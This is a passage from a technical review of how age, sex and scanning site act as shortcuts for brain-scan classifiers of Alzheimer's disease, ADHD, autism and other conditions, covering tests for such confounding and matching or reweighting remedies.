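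The figures below are for the baseline that the team built for comparison with MUCRAN, an adversarial network. The baseline is a plain convolutional network trained only to predict the Alzheimer's label. The team trained ten copies of it and averaged their predictions. They also reported accuracy for the subset of scans on which the copies agreed, defined as an averaged prediction above 0.90 for either label. The age-matched sample has equal numbers of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, all over 55, with similar ages in both groups.

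| Baseline network | All test scans | Age-matched sample |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 74.0% of 18,914 | 57.9% of 3,948 |
| Scans on which the ten copies agreed | 85.8% of 8,979 | 68.4% of 1,238 |

A 2022 preprint of the same study gives slightly different pooled accuracies, including 72.4% instead of 74.0%, but only the published version's pooled scan counts add up.

The network's accuracy fell by 16 points on all scans and by 17 on those where the copies agreed. Across the five test sets, the loss ranged from 14 points on later scans from Massachusetts General to 20 points on later scans from Brigham and Women's. The copies agreed on 31% of the matched scans, compared with 47% of all scans, which suggests that some cases had been easy because of age differences.

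Testing at another hospital changed accuracy much less. Without age matching, the network was right 77% of the time on later scans from its own hospital and 73% to 82% of the time on the four sets from elsewhere. In each of these sets, people with Alzheimer's disease differed significantly in age from the others. An external test, on people from a hospital that contributed no training data, is usually harder than an internal one, but it cannot reveal an age shortcut if the new hospital has the same age gap.

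### A lost shortcut or a harder task

Accuracy may have dropped because the network could no longer use age as a shortcut in the matched sample, but that sample is also harder for a network that has never used age as a shortcut. Leaving out everyone aged 55 or under removes the easiest controls, whose brains have not yet shrunk much with age.

*Age Correction in Dementia* offers some support for this second explanation. It used a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that finds the boundary best separating two groups. The classifier was 83.0% accurate at telling people with Alzheimer's disease from controls. The patients it missed were significantly younger than the controls it mistook for patients, as one would expect if it confused the effects of ageing with those of the disease. Correcting the scans for age raised accuracy slightly, to 85.0%, and removed the age difference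 between the two kinds of error. The correction should have lowered accuracy if the classifier had been benefiting from an age shortcut, so age seems instead to have been a source of error in that sample. The comparison rests on only about 27 misclassified people, though, and the age gap between patients and controls may be much smaller in a research sample than in hospital records.

A difference in the share of patients may also explain part of the drop at Mass General Brigham. Leming and colleagues report plain accuracy, which depends on that share, and the matched sample is half patients whereas the full test sets need not be. A network that recognised 80% of controls and 36% of patients at every age would be right 76% of the time if one person in ten were a patient, but 58% of the time if half were. These scores are close to the real ones, although age plays no part in them. Balanced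 accuracy on both samples would show how much of the drop came from the change in the share of patients.

Poor scans are a less likely explanation for the low score, because a network of the same design, trained to recognise sex in people without Alzheimer's disease, was right 82% of the time. Leming and colleagues suspect that labelling errors are the cause, since a prescription is an imperfect sign of Alzheimer's disease. But wrong labels would also lower accuracy on the full test set, so they can't easily explain the difference.

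A memory clinic's patients resemble the matched sample, so 74% would overstate the network's accuracy there, whatever caused the drop. The cause matters for improving the network, because balancing the training data can remove a shortcut but cannot remove the signs of ageing from healthy old brains. To distinguish a shortcut from overlap in eye and chest images, Sharma pairs each patient with a control of the same sex and within two years of the same age, retrains on the pairs, and checks whether deleting the information about age and sex still makes the diagnosis worse.

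### When personal data do as well as the scan

Another way to judge a reported accuracy is to compare it with what a classifier could achieve without the scan. In 2011 the ADHD-200 Global Competition invited teams to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from resting-state functional MRI scans of children and adolescents. The organisers supplied scans and diagnoses for 776 participants, and teams had to classify another 197 as healthy, ADHD combined type or ADHD inattentive type.

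Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012), in *ADHD-200 Global Competition*, describe an entry that used no scans. Their logistic classifier, which adds up weighted inputs to give a probability for each diagnosis, took the scanning site, age, sex, handedness and three IQ scores as inputs. It was right 62.52% of the time, the highest accuracy among the 21 teams.

Brown and colleagues had first tried to identify ADHD from scans. In cross-validation on the 668 participants with good scans, their best classifier using functional MRI distinguished participants with either type of ADHD from healthy ones with 70.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the best classifier using personal data. Labeling everyone healthy would have been 64.2% accurate. They used logistic classifiers and support vector machines, so the result does not show what a modern deep network could extract from the same scans.

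The personal data predicted diagnosis because the groups differed in several ways. Boys made up 52% of the healthy participants, 82% of those with the combined type and 73% of those with the inattentive type. Ranking participants by sex alone would give an AUROC of about 0.63. Guessing from sex alone would be no more accurate than always guessing "healthy", because healthy participants outnumbered those with ADHD among both boys and girls. Average IQ was 7 to 10 points lower in the ADHD groups, and average age differed by about a year at most.

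Site was also a useful but unreliable cue. All of the roughly 66 Pittsburgh participants in the training data were healthy, but four of the nine in the test data had ADHD. Sex is likely to be more reliable, because ADHD is also more common in boys outside the study. By Rao and colleagues' definition, sex is a confound here only to the extent that the sample exaggerates or understates the sex difference in ADHD rates.

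The competition shows that 70.7% accuracy from a scan would have been a poor result, given what a short questionnaire and an IQ test could achieve. Without that comparison, the gain of more than six percentage points over calling everyone healthy might have looked like progress towards a brain-based diagnosis. The competition does not establish that the scan-based classifiers relied on sex or IQ.

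The opposite approach is to remove the demographic differences first, then test how well scans still predict a diagnosis. Easley, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Opaque ontology*, did this for 17 groups of mental and neurological diagnoses in UK Biobank. They paired 5,861 people with a diagnosis with healthy controls of the same sex and similar age and head motion. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on measurements from structural and functional scans. Support vector machines and a nearest-neighbour method, which like random forests are not deep networks, gave similar results.

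For most of the diagnoses, accuracy was not significantly above the 50% chance level. From structural scans alone, only demyelinating diseases, which damage the insulation around nerve fibres, stood out, at 68%. After Easley and colleagues corrected for having tried 20 sets of measurements, only depression remained significant. Sociodemographic data predicted depression best, at 58%, although some functional measurements also beat chance. Because the groups were matched on age and sex, the 58% must have come from other differences in people's circumstances.

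Easley and colleagues then used the same classifiers and brain measurements to separate the oldest participants from the youngest. The best structural measurements gave 90% accuracy with 246 people and 94% with 2,676. This is easier than detecting a gap of a few years, but it shows how much more these measurements reveal about age than about most diagnoses. If a study of depression recruited patients who were much older than the controls, age could easily be the strongest signal in the scans.

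Brain scans may still hold information about these disorders despite the near-chance results. Easley and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the diagnostic categories, which come from health records and may group together people with quite different conditions. The results suggest that when a study reports high accuracy for a psychiatric diagnosis, it is worth checking closely how the researchers chose the controls, though they do not show that earlier, more accurate classifiers relied on age.

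### Sex and grip strength

Sex can account for most of a prediction even when the target is not a disorder. In *Confounds in neuroimaging*, Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022) tried to predict the grip strength of healthy young adults from brain scans, hoping to find the brain's contribution to muscle strength. They fitted a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, not a deep network, to combined structural, diffusion and functional scans from 970 participants in the Human Connectome Project, and tested it on 75 others.

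The predictions had an R² of 0.536, meaning they accounted for about 54% of the variation in strength. When Weber and colleagues subtracted the average for each sex from the brain measurements and the strength scores, R² fell to 0.075.

In the test group, men had an average strength score of 126 and women 109, with little overlap. The averages and spreads that Weber and colleagues report imply that predicting each person's strength as the average for their sex would give an R² of about 0.67. Sex alone would therefore have predicted strength better than the five sets of brain measurements did. Sex could be predicted from the same measurements with 93% accuracy, and the regression weights for predicting strength resembled those for predicting sex.

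The value of 0.075 is a fair estimate of how well the scans distinguish stronger from weaker people of the same sex. It may underestimate the brain's role in strength, because subtracting the averages would also remove any brain difference that helps make men stronger. When Weber and colleagues did the reverse and removed strength from the brain measurements, accuracy at identifying sex fell from 93% to 69%, but this doesn't mean that sex is mostly a by-product of grip strength. When two variables are this closely linked, removing either one takes away much of the signal for the other, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show which one the scan reflects more directly.

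### People unlike those in the training data

Matching patients and controls on age and sex removes those shortcuts, but a classifier trained on matched groups can still fail on people of other ages. Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022) studied this in autism in *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*. They used logistic regression, not deep networks, to classify functional scans from two collections, the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) and the Healthy Brain Network (HBN).

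They first paired each autistic person with a control by propensity score, estimated from age, sex and scanning site. This left 290 people in ABIDE and 126 in HBN. They sorted the pairs by score into ten groups, trained on five and tested on each of the others, and repeated this for all 252 possible choices of five training groups. For each test, they measured how far the test group's scores were from those of the training groups.

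In ABIDE, the AUROC fell as this distance from the training data grew (correlation −0.67), but in HBN it rose (correlation 0.41). ABIDE had only five female participants, whereas 36% of those in HBN were female. When Benkarim and colleagues analysed the HBN males and females separately, performance fell with distance in both groups. They reproduced both the rise and the fall in simulated data by changing where along the range of scores autistic people and controls differed most, which suggests that some groups are easier to classify than others.

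An age shortcut probably didn't cause the fall in accuracy in ABIDE, because the two classes had similar ages. The signs of autism may instead change with age. Benkarim and colleagues cite evidence that connections within the default mode network, a set of regions most active at rest, are often unusually strong in autistic children and unusually weak in autistic adults. A classifier that learned the pattern in children would then apply the wrong pattern to adults.

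Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, come closer to the reversed age gap. They predicted whether people scored high or low on tests of memory, vocabulary, reasoning and other abilities, again from functional connectivity. Their main model was a linear support vector machine, and neural networks gave similar results. The main model beat chance on 14 of 16 measures in a group of Yale participants, but it repeatedly misclassified the same people.

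The people the models misclassified tended not to fit the sample's profile of a high or low scorer. For example, younger and more educated participants usually scored higher, and the models often misclassified older people with high scores and well-educated people with low ones. Race, overall cognitive ability and head motion were related to the errors in the same way, though the models had received none of this information directly.

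Greene and colleagues then trained new models on the people whom the Yale models had usually classified correctly, and tested these models on people whom models in a second dataset, from the University of California, Los Angeles, had usually misclassified. Accuracy was below chance, and the same happened in the other direction. When they swapped the connections that counted towards a high score with those that counted towards a low one, accuracy on such people rose to 64% on average, and to 76% when the second dataset was the Human Connectome Project. A shortcut behaves this way when its link to the label reverses, as *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* found for sex with deep networks and deliberately skewed data. Greene and colleagues did not skew their data, and the reversal came from people who did not fit the sample's pattern.

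In most cases, connectivity was still related to test scores after Greene and colleagues adjusted for all the recorded covariates, so the models had not learned only the profile. Age was one of five covariates linked to the errors, and sex was not among them, so matching high and low scorers on age and sex alone would have left much of the profile in place.

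## How can researchers test whether a classifier relies on age or sex?

Some tests need only a list of predictions and the patients' ages, while others need dozens of retrained classifiers or a second network that edits the classifier's features. The tests also measure different things, so a classifier can pass one and fail another.

### The demographics-only baseline

Researchers can compare the scan classifier with a demographics-only baseline, a classifier that receives age, sex and similar data but no scan. Both classifiers use the same training set and the same test set. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, call this "prediction from confounds". In one example, they predicted scores on a reasoning test taken by some 600 adults aged 18 to 88 in CamCan, a Cambridge study of ageing. Predictions from the scans' functional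 connectivity were off by 4.10 points on average, no better than predictions from age alone, which were off by 4.03.

A baseline that performs as well as the scan classifier casts doubt on the scan's usefulness, but it does not show which cue the classifier uses. In the invented study, a classifier that used only the hippocampus would perform worse than age alone without using any shortcut. Beating the baseline is also weak evidence that a classifier avoids shortcuts, since the classifier that combined the hippocampus and age had a higher AUROC than age alone and still did badly once the age gap disappeared.

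A classifier can also beat an age-and-sex baseline without detecting the disorder. *Quantifying Confounding Bias in Neuroimaging Datasets with Causal Inference* (Wachinger, Becker and colleagues, 2019) pooled 12,207 scans from 15 studies, mainly of healthy people, and trained a random forest to predict which study a scan came from. Age and sex gave 42.2% accuracy, and measurements of brain volume and cortical thickness gave 73.3%, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. Disease can hardly explain the extra 31 points, which presumably reflect differences in scanners, processing and recruitment. If one of those studies had supplied most of the patients for a diagnostic classifier, the classifier could have comfortably beaten an age-and-sex baseline by recognising the study.

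### Scoring on people whose ages match

The next test keeps the classifier the same and changes the people it is tested on, as Leming and colleagues did when they scored their Alzheimer's network on an age-matched sample. Matching on sex only requires counting the men and women in each group. Matching on age is harder because age is continuous, and Chyzhyk and colleagues propose a procedure for it called confound-isolating cross-validation.

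The procedure first estimates how common each combination of covariate and target is in the full sample, and how common it would be if the two were unrelated. It then discards four people at a time, drawn at random but with a preference for over-represented combinations, such as young people with high reasoning scores. When a fifth of the sample is left, those people become the test set and the discarded people become the training set. The process repeats with new random draws. In the CamCan data, the correlation between age and reasoning score started at −0.67, reached −0.17 after half the people had been removed, and ended close to zero. Age and reasoning score remain linked in the training set, so a model can still learn the shortcut, but the shortcut can't help it on the test set.

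Chyzhyk and colleagues tried this on three problems, using a linear model on functional connectivity, not a deep network. In two of the problems, the target was age and the covariate was head motion, because older people move more in the scanner. Each cell below gives the average error, followed in brackets by the chance level, which is the error after shuffling the targets.

| Target | Covariate | Ordinary cross-validation | Test set without the link | Covariate alone |
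|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score, CamCan | Age | 4.10 (6.05) | 4.31 (4.60) | 4.03 (5.70) |
| Age, CamCan | Head motion | 6.17 (16.00) | 6.49 (15.21) | 13.74 (15.22) |
| Age, UK Biobank | Head motion | 4.82 (6.95) | 5.08 (7.26) | 6.24 (6.29) |

In the first row, the model's advantage over chance shrank from about 1.9 points to 0.3 (p = 0.06). Its error rose only from 4.10 to 4.31, but the chance level fell from 6.05 to 4.60, presumably because the people left in the test set had more similar scores. Chyzhyk and colleagues conclude that age accounts for all of the prediction. Age clearly explains most of the model's apparent success, but with only about 120 people in each test set, a weak remaining signal is hard to rule out. The two predictions of age kept nearly all of their advantage, so they did not depend on head motion.

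The method fails when the covariate and the target are too closely linked, because few people depart from the pattern and the same ones end up in every test set. Chyzhyk and colleagues therefore checked their test sets and found that they overlapped by 27% to 36%, compared with the 20% expected from unrelated draws. Controlling for several covariates at once would require a much larger sample, so they suggest isolating the strongest one. As with the Alzheimer's scans, a classifier may also score lower on matched people because they are harder to classify.

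### Two tests on the list of predictions

Matching the test set excludes most participants. The method in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) keeps them all and requires each person's true diagnosis, classifier output and covariate value.

Spisak's partial confounder test examines whether a classifier's output still depends on age among people with the same diagnosis. A simple correlation between output and age can't show this, because if the patients are older than the controls, even a perfect classifier gives older people higher scores on average. The test first models how age varies with diagnosis, then makes many shuffled copies of the ages that preserve this relationship. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is close to shuffling the ages separately among patients and controls. The p-value is the share of shuffled copies that fit the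 output at least as well as the real ages do, so a small value is evidence of bias.

The full confounder test starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the covariate alone drives the predictions, and checks whether the output tracks the diagnosis among people of the same age. A small p-value is desirable here because it means that the classifier has learned something besides age. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study of UK Biobank data, ran both tests, and its explanation of the two p-values helps readers avoid confusing them.

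In simulations with 1,000 people, the partial test detected a covariate at least 94% of the time when the covariate contributed only 4% of the variation in the predictions. With 100 people, the covariate had to contribute about 12% for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time. The false-positive rate stayed at the nominal 5% except when the data were extremely non-normal.

Spisak then tested two linear models of functional connectivity. One predicted reasoning scores for 999 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, and the other separated 402 autistic people from 464 controls in ABIDE with an AUROC of 0.71.

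| Model | Covariate | Variation in the true target explained by the covariate | Variation in the predictions explained by the covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | Age group | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Reasoning score | Acquisition period | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Autism | Scanning centre | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Autism | Head motion | 2.8% | 11.1% |

The partial test found bias in all four cases (p < 0.0001), and the last two columns show why. If a model's output depended on age only through the target, age would explain about 0.1% of the output's variation, which is the 1.1% of the target's variation that age explains multiplied by the 9.5% that the model explains. Age actually explained 3.4%. For head motion and autism, the same calculation gives 0.4%, but head motion explained 11.1%.

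The partial test cannot distinguish reliance on age as a shortcut from an overlap between the effects of ageing and disease. The hippocampus shrinks with normal ageing, so a classifier that looked only at the hippocampus would give older controls higher scores than younger ones. The test would then indicate bias even if the classifier had been trained on age-matched patients and controls. In dementia research, any classifier's scores can be expected to depend somewhat on age within each diagnosis, so the size of that dependence is more informative than its p-value.

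### How easily could age or sex mislead a classifier?

The tests so far describe one trained classifier. Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu (2019), in *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems*, wanted to know which covariates pose a risk of confounding, regardless of the imbalance in a given sample. They were dissatisfied with an older method, in which researchers shuffle the diagnoses among people who share the same value of the covariate, retrain the classifier, and attribute any remaining accuracy to the covariate. Suppose that 95% of the men are patients and 95% of the women are healthy. Shuffling within each sex still leaves about 90% of the labels correct, so the classifier can still learn real signs of the disorder, and the resulting accuracy is wrongly attributed to sex. In their simulations, the method flagged a covariate that had no effect on the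 data.

Their Confounding Index works by creating the bias on purpose, at every strength. For sex, the steps are as follows.

1. Train a classifier on equal numbers of male patients, female patients, male controls and female controls. The bias *b* is 0.
2. Retrain it with *b* raised in steps to 1, keeping the groups the same size. At *b* = 0.5, three-quarters of the patients are men and three-quarters of the controls are women. At *b* = 1, all of them are.
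3. Test each classifier twice, once on male patients and female controls, which suits the bias, and once on female patients and male controls, which contradicts it.
4. Average the gap between the two AUROCs over all values of *b*:

 Φ = ∫₀¹ [AUROC(suits the bias) − AUROC(contradicts the bias)] d*b*

5. Repeat everything with the sexes swapped, and take the larger of the two results.

A classifier scores 0 if it ignores sex and 1 if it switches to sex as soon as sex carries any information. The first AUROC should rise steadily with *b* and the second should fall. If neither version behaves that way, the index is undefined, and the likely cause is another covariate that the researchers failed to match.

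Ferrari and colleagues applied the index to autism, using structural scans from both ABIDE collections, which together include 2,226 people. They trained a logistic regression on 296 measurements of brain structure. The index was 0.01 (error 0.06) for handedness, 0.43 for sex and 0.54 for scanning site. For age, they compared bands about three years wide. The index was clearly above zero for two neighbouring bands in the late teens, and it passed 0.6 when the bands were 11 years apart. This reversed test for age is still missing for deep networks.

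The index of 0.43 for sex means that the two AUROCs differ by 0.43 on average, which is a large gap for a task as hard as recognising autism. The index measures how susceptible the classifier is to a sex shortcut, but a network trained on groups with the same share of men has no such shortcut to learn, however high the index. The value also applies only to this classifier and these measurements, and a network that reads whole images might be more or less susceptible. The method requires new training runs for every point on the curve, and matching on IQ, site and age left only about 150 people for the sex estimate, because ABIDE has only 142 autistic girls and women.

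### Looking inside the network

None of these tests opens the network. Rane, Kim and colleagues, in *DeepRepViz*, do so with a score that combines how well a network encodes a covariate with how much it uses it. Their Con-score is

Con-score = *R*² × |cos θ|

The first factor measures how well a linear probe can predict the covariate from the features in the last layer. The second depends on θ, the angle between the probe's weights (*v* in the earlier formula) and the weights that produce the diagnosis (*w*). A network that encodes sex perfectly but in a direction at right angles to the diagnosis weights scores 0. The score approaches 1 only when the probe is accurate and the two sets of weights point in the same direction. A web tool also plots each person's position in the last layer, coloured by any covariate.

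In simulations with two features, the score was highest when the line separating the diagnoses coincided with the line separating the two values of the covariate. Rane and colleagues then trained a 3D ResNet-50 on structural scans from 12,000 people in UK Biobank and scored eight covariates for each of three tasks. When the network distinguished chronic alcohol users from non-users, sex scored highest, at 0.35, and the plot showed that most of the people it labelled as chronic alcohol users were men. When it predicted completion time on the trail making test, a cognitive test, age scored 0.3. When it predicted sex, total brain volume scored 0.18 and the other covariates scored close to zero. The first two networks explained only 2.6% and 6.6% of the variation in their targets, so they cannot have learned much besides sex and age.

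Rane and colleagues state that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for a confound. For example, men may well drink more than women in the population where the classifier will be used, which would make the link with sex partly real. A low score can also mislead, because when features are correlated, two quite different sets of weights can rank people in nearly the same order. The diagnosis may therefore still depend on sex even when the angle is wide. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (Wong, Pegios and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure of alignment for medical images in general.

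Probes also test only one covariate at a time. If a network relies on sex, then income and body mass index will look important too, because they are correlated with sex. The method in *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) divides the variation in a layer among the diagnosis and all the recorded covariates together, and assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor. In simulated images, as the correlation between irrelevant and relevant covariates increased from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe attributed to the irrelevant ones rose 8- to 12-fold, while ICON's estimate hardly changed. The researchers also audited a network that had never seen a certain artificial mark in training, using photographs of skin lesions in which the mark was strongly linked to melanoma. The probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the mark, and ICON less than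 1%.

They also applied ICON to a 3D ResNet-18 that recognised binge drinkers among middle-aged and older people in UK Biobank with 60% accuracy, where chance was 50%. ICON singled out sex from 30 candidate covariates, while the probe's results were ambiguous. Two methods have thus found a sex shortcut in networks that predict drinking from UK Biobank scans, though both methods come from the same group.

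### Changing the attribute and watching the diagnosis

Alignment is still indirect evidence. A more direct test is to change the apparent sex or site while keeping everything else about the person the same. Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this for Parkinson's disease in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, using structural scans of 426 patients and 409 healthy people from nine sites. They trained a generative model on the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer, used it to remove the attribute from those activations rather than from the scans, and passed the result to the last layer to get a new diagnosis.

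Removing site lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing sex changed it by 0.004. Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude that the classifier used site as a shortcut and did not use sex. Removing information with a generative model goes further than deleting a single direction, as Achara and colleagues did, because it can in principle remove information spread over many features.

The test for sex could not have found a shortcut if Parkinson's was equally common among the men and women here, as it was in Souza and colleagues' collection. The result for site depends on the generative model cleanly separating the effects of site from those of disease. If one site recruited sicker patients, removing the effects of site could also remove real signs of Parkinson's.

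Researchers can test for this by editing the image itself, which avoids working on internal features and gives a result for each person. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes such an experiment on X-rays. The researchers linked fluid around the lungs to the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at several strengths, and counted how many predictions changed when they altered only the direction. As the link grew stronger, the AUROC on edited images fell towards chance, while the AUROC on the originals declined more gradually. They also trained some classifiers on edited images as a remedy, and tested those with edits from a different generator, since a classifier could otherwise look robust just from being used to one generator's edits.

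Like the reversed test, this kind of test should work better for sex than for age in brain scans, because an edit that makes a brain look older has to shrink it, which also makes it look more diseased.

### What a careful study would report

A careful study starts with checks that don't require retraining the network, as long as the test people are already separate from the training data. It reports the ages and sexes of patients and controls separately, for both the training and the test data. It gives the AUROC of a demographics-only baseline on the same test people as the network. It also gives the network's score on a matched subset, with the number of people left and the chance level for that subset. For each covariate, it reports the partial confounder test and the share of the variation in the predictions that the covariate explains.

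If the matched score drops or the partial test finds a sizeable bias, researchers can only distinguish a shortcut from a harder task or an overlap by running an experiment. The most convincing one is probably to retrain on matched groups and compare the original and retrained networks on the same matched people. If matching would leave too few people, researchers can alter the attribute instead. The Confounding Index is most useful earlier, for deciding what to match on. Ferrari and colleagues point out that many autism studies accept only right-handed people. Handedness had an index near zero, so these studies seem to have excluded participants unnecessarily.

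All of these tests require data on the covariate, but not necessarily in the training set. Spisak notes that researchers can test a finished model on an outside sample with a richer set of variables, and they can use probes and ICON the same way. But if no dataset records head motion or income, researchers can't include it in a baseline or remove it by matching, and finding no reliance on age or sex doesn't show that the classifier ignores it. When only age or sex is missing, a second network could estimate it from the scan, though a diseased brain may look older than it is.

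Two methods offer partial help with unrecorded covariates. ICON reports how much of a layer's variation the recorded covariates and the diagnosis leave unexplained. A large remainder may point to an unrecorded shortcut, or to a known covariate that the network encodes in a way a linear method misses. Wachinger and colleagues compared two explanations for the link between age, sex and the volume of each of 22 brain structures in healthy people: either age and sex influence the volume, or a hidden common cause produces all three. They preferred whichever model described the data more compactly. The first explanation did best in the Human Connectome Project, which used a single dedicated scanner. In five other collections, including the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative, it had no advantage on average. Researchers can use this comparison to assess a collection before training a classifier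 on it, but the result depends on the assumed form of the hidden cause, which Wachinger and colleagues limited to a single variable.

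## How does balancing change the influence of age and sex?

Balancing weakens a shortcut only if it weakens the link between the covariate and the diagnosis in the training data. In the invented study, the age rule is 80% accurate even with equal numbers of patients and controls, and only covariate matching lowers its accuracy to 50%.

Matching helps when the classifier can learn something better than age, such as the small hippocampus in that study. A classifier trained on everyone relies on age because it is the stronger cue. In the matched sample, age doesn't help predict the label, so the best available rule is to use hippocampus size.

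| Training data | Accuracy, same age gap | Accuracy, no age gap | Accuracy, reversed age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full study | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Matched sample | 70% | 70% | 70% |

With matching, the classifier loses 10 points in a hospital with the original age gap, but gains 20 where patients and controls have the same ages and 50 where the gap is reversed. This is an ideal case because one covariate with two values is easy to match exactly. Real ages are continuous, and a real study usually has several covariates.

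### Matching on five covariates at once

Leming and Suckling built their matching algorithm for 16,970 functional scans from UK Biobank, some taken at rest and some during a task in which participants looked at faces and shapes. The classes were men and women, matched on age, head size and three measures of head motion, but the algorithm would work the same way for patients and controls.

1. Divide the range of each covariate into bins of equal width. With three bins, ages from 40 to 70 become 40–50, 50–60 and 60–70.
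2. Keep a man's scan only if a woman's scan falls into the same bin on all five covariates, and the other way round. This gives equal numbers of men and women.
3. Compare the sexes on each covariate with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks everyone by the covariate and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.
4. If the test gives a p-value of 0.10 or less for a covariate, divide that covariate into more bins and repeat. Stop when every p-value is above 0.10.

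Starting with wide bins and narrowing them only as far as necessary keeps the sample large, because narrow bins leave more people without a match. Leming and Suckling then repeated the procedure to match resting scans with task scans, because people move differently during a task, but this time they did not force equal numbers.

A single matched sample leaves out many people. To include more of them, Leming and Suckling drew 300 random matched samples and trained a separate network on each. They averaged the predictions for every scan that appeared in more than one test set. Across the 300 networks, 14,683 scans, or 86.5% of the collection, were in a test set at least once.

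The networks had an average AUROC of 0.80 individually, and their averaged predictions reached 0.85. The averaged predictions were much more accurate on resting scans (AUROC 0.89) than on task scans (0.77). The five covariates were nearly uninformative within each matched sample, so the individual networks' performance must come almost entirely from other differences between men's and women's scans.

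The AUROC of 0.85 is harder to interpret. Each network's own test set was matched, but the pool of 14,683 scans counts each scan once and contains most of the collection, so the men in it probably have larger heads than the women. Averaging many networks cancels some of their individual errors, which alone would raise the AUROC. The difference in head size may also have raised it by making the pool easier to classify.

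Leming and Suckling did not train on unmatched data, so their study cannot show how much matching changed the result. They argued that the comparison would add little, because a network trained on unmatched data would very likely score higher by using the confounds. That is a reasonable guess, but readers would need to know the size of the difference to judge the published scores of unmatched classifiers.

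### How much difference can a p-value above 0.10 hide?

A non-significant test does not mean that two groups are equal. For the Mann-Whitney test, it is possible to work out exactly how unequal they can be, because its statistic is the AUROC in another form. If *U* is the statistic and the classes contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, then *U* / (*n*₁*n*₂) is the AUROC of a classifier that ranks people by the covariate and nothing else. When the groups do not differ, this AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

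√( (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12 *n*₁*n*₂) ).

A two-sided p-value stays above 0.10 as long as the AUROC is within 1.645 standard deviations of 0.5. The table gives the largest age-only AUROC that meets this condition.

| People in each class | Largest age-only AUROC with p above 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 0.51 |

The criterion is strict with thousands of people, but with 25 patients and 25 controls it allows a gap in mean age of about half a standard deviation, or roughly four years if the standard deviation is eight years. In the ADNI sample where age alone gives an AUROC of 0.58, the two groups differ so little in age that a random sample of 50 patients and 50 controls would often pass without matching.

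This weakness affects the algorithm's stopping rule. Narrower bins raise the p-value by making the groups more alike. They also leave fewer people, which raises the p-value even if the groups are no more alike than before. In a small study, the algorithm can therefore stop because too few people are left to detect a difference. A measure that does not depend on sample size, such as the standardised difference, is safer. This is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Rao and colleagues used it to check their own method.

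The test also misses differences that do not raise one group's ranks overall. Suppose half the patients are 50 and half are 80, while every control is 65. The age-only AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the test detects no difference, but the rule "anyone aged 65 is a control" classifies everyone correctly. A neural network can easily learn such a rule. Pairing people within bins prevents this if the bins are narrow, but the algorithm does not narrow them if the p-value is high from the start.

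### Matching in mixed and clinical collections

Leming, Górriz and Suckling (2020) applied an earlier version of the procedure to autism in *Ensemble deep learning on large, mixed-site fMRI datasets in autism*. They assembled 43,838 functional scans of 17,614 people from nine collections. For the autism task, they matched autistic people and controls on age, with a p-value above 0.05 as the criterion, and took equal numbers of both from each collection. The equal-numbers rule excluded nearly all of the 16,970 scans from UK Biobank, which had only eight autistic participants. Each of the 300 networks used about 4,000 scans.

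With about 2,000 scans in each class, the age criterion allows an age-only AUROC of no more than about 0.52. The networks averaged 0.61, and their combined predictions reached 0.68. Neither age alone nor collection alone can explain much of that performance. However, Leming and colleagues did not match on sex in the autism task. Doctors diagnose autism far more often in boys than in girls, and networks of the same design could distinguish the sexes with an average AUROC of 0.69. The networks could therefore still use sex as a shortcut unless the controls happened to include the same share of boys.

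The largest study to apply balancing to a disorder, *Construction of a confounder-free clinical MRI dataset* (Leming, Das and Im, 2022), started with 467,464 brain scans from the Mass General Brigham hospitals. It identified 18 technical and demographic factors that are easy to detect from a scan or that correlate with Alzheimer's disease. Matching on these left 287,367 files, or 61%. On the matched data, an ensemble of 3D ResNet-50 networks achieved an AUROC of 0.82 in distinguishing healthy controls from people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment.

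Leming and colleagues also showed that confounds in the hospital data could inflate a classifier's performance and that matching could correct this. The AUROC of 0.82 is good evidence that a network can find signs of disease without relying on those 18 factors. They matched on more factors than Rao and colleagues' definition requires. Under that definition, a factor that is visible in the scan but unrelated to the diagnosis is not a confound, so matching on it removes people without removing a shortcut.

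The 0.82 is not comparable with the 57.9% accuracy that Leming and colleagues later reported for their baseline network on age-matched people. The later study matched the test sample to measure a loss in performance, whereas the earlier one matched the training data to prevent one. The two studies also used different measures and counted different people as patients.

### Weighting and copying instead of discarding

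Reweighting keeps everyone in the training set but changes how much each person counts. Rao and colleagues derived the weights from the goal of training, a small average error in the population of interest. A training sample with too many old patients gives a poor estimate of that average. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each person's error by the probability of their combination of scan, diagnosis and covariate in the population, divided by its probability in the sample.

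Nobody can estimate such a ratio for whole scans, which contain far too many numbers. Rao and colleagues therefore assumed that people with the same diagnosis and the same covariate have similar scans in the sample and in the population. The scan then drops out of the ratio. If the covariate is also unrelated to the diagnosis in the population, and each is as common there as in the sample, the weight of person *i* becomes

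*w*ᵢ = P(*y*ᵢ) / P(*y*ᵢ | *c*ᵢ),

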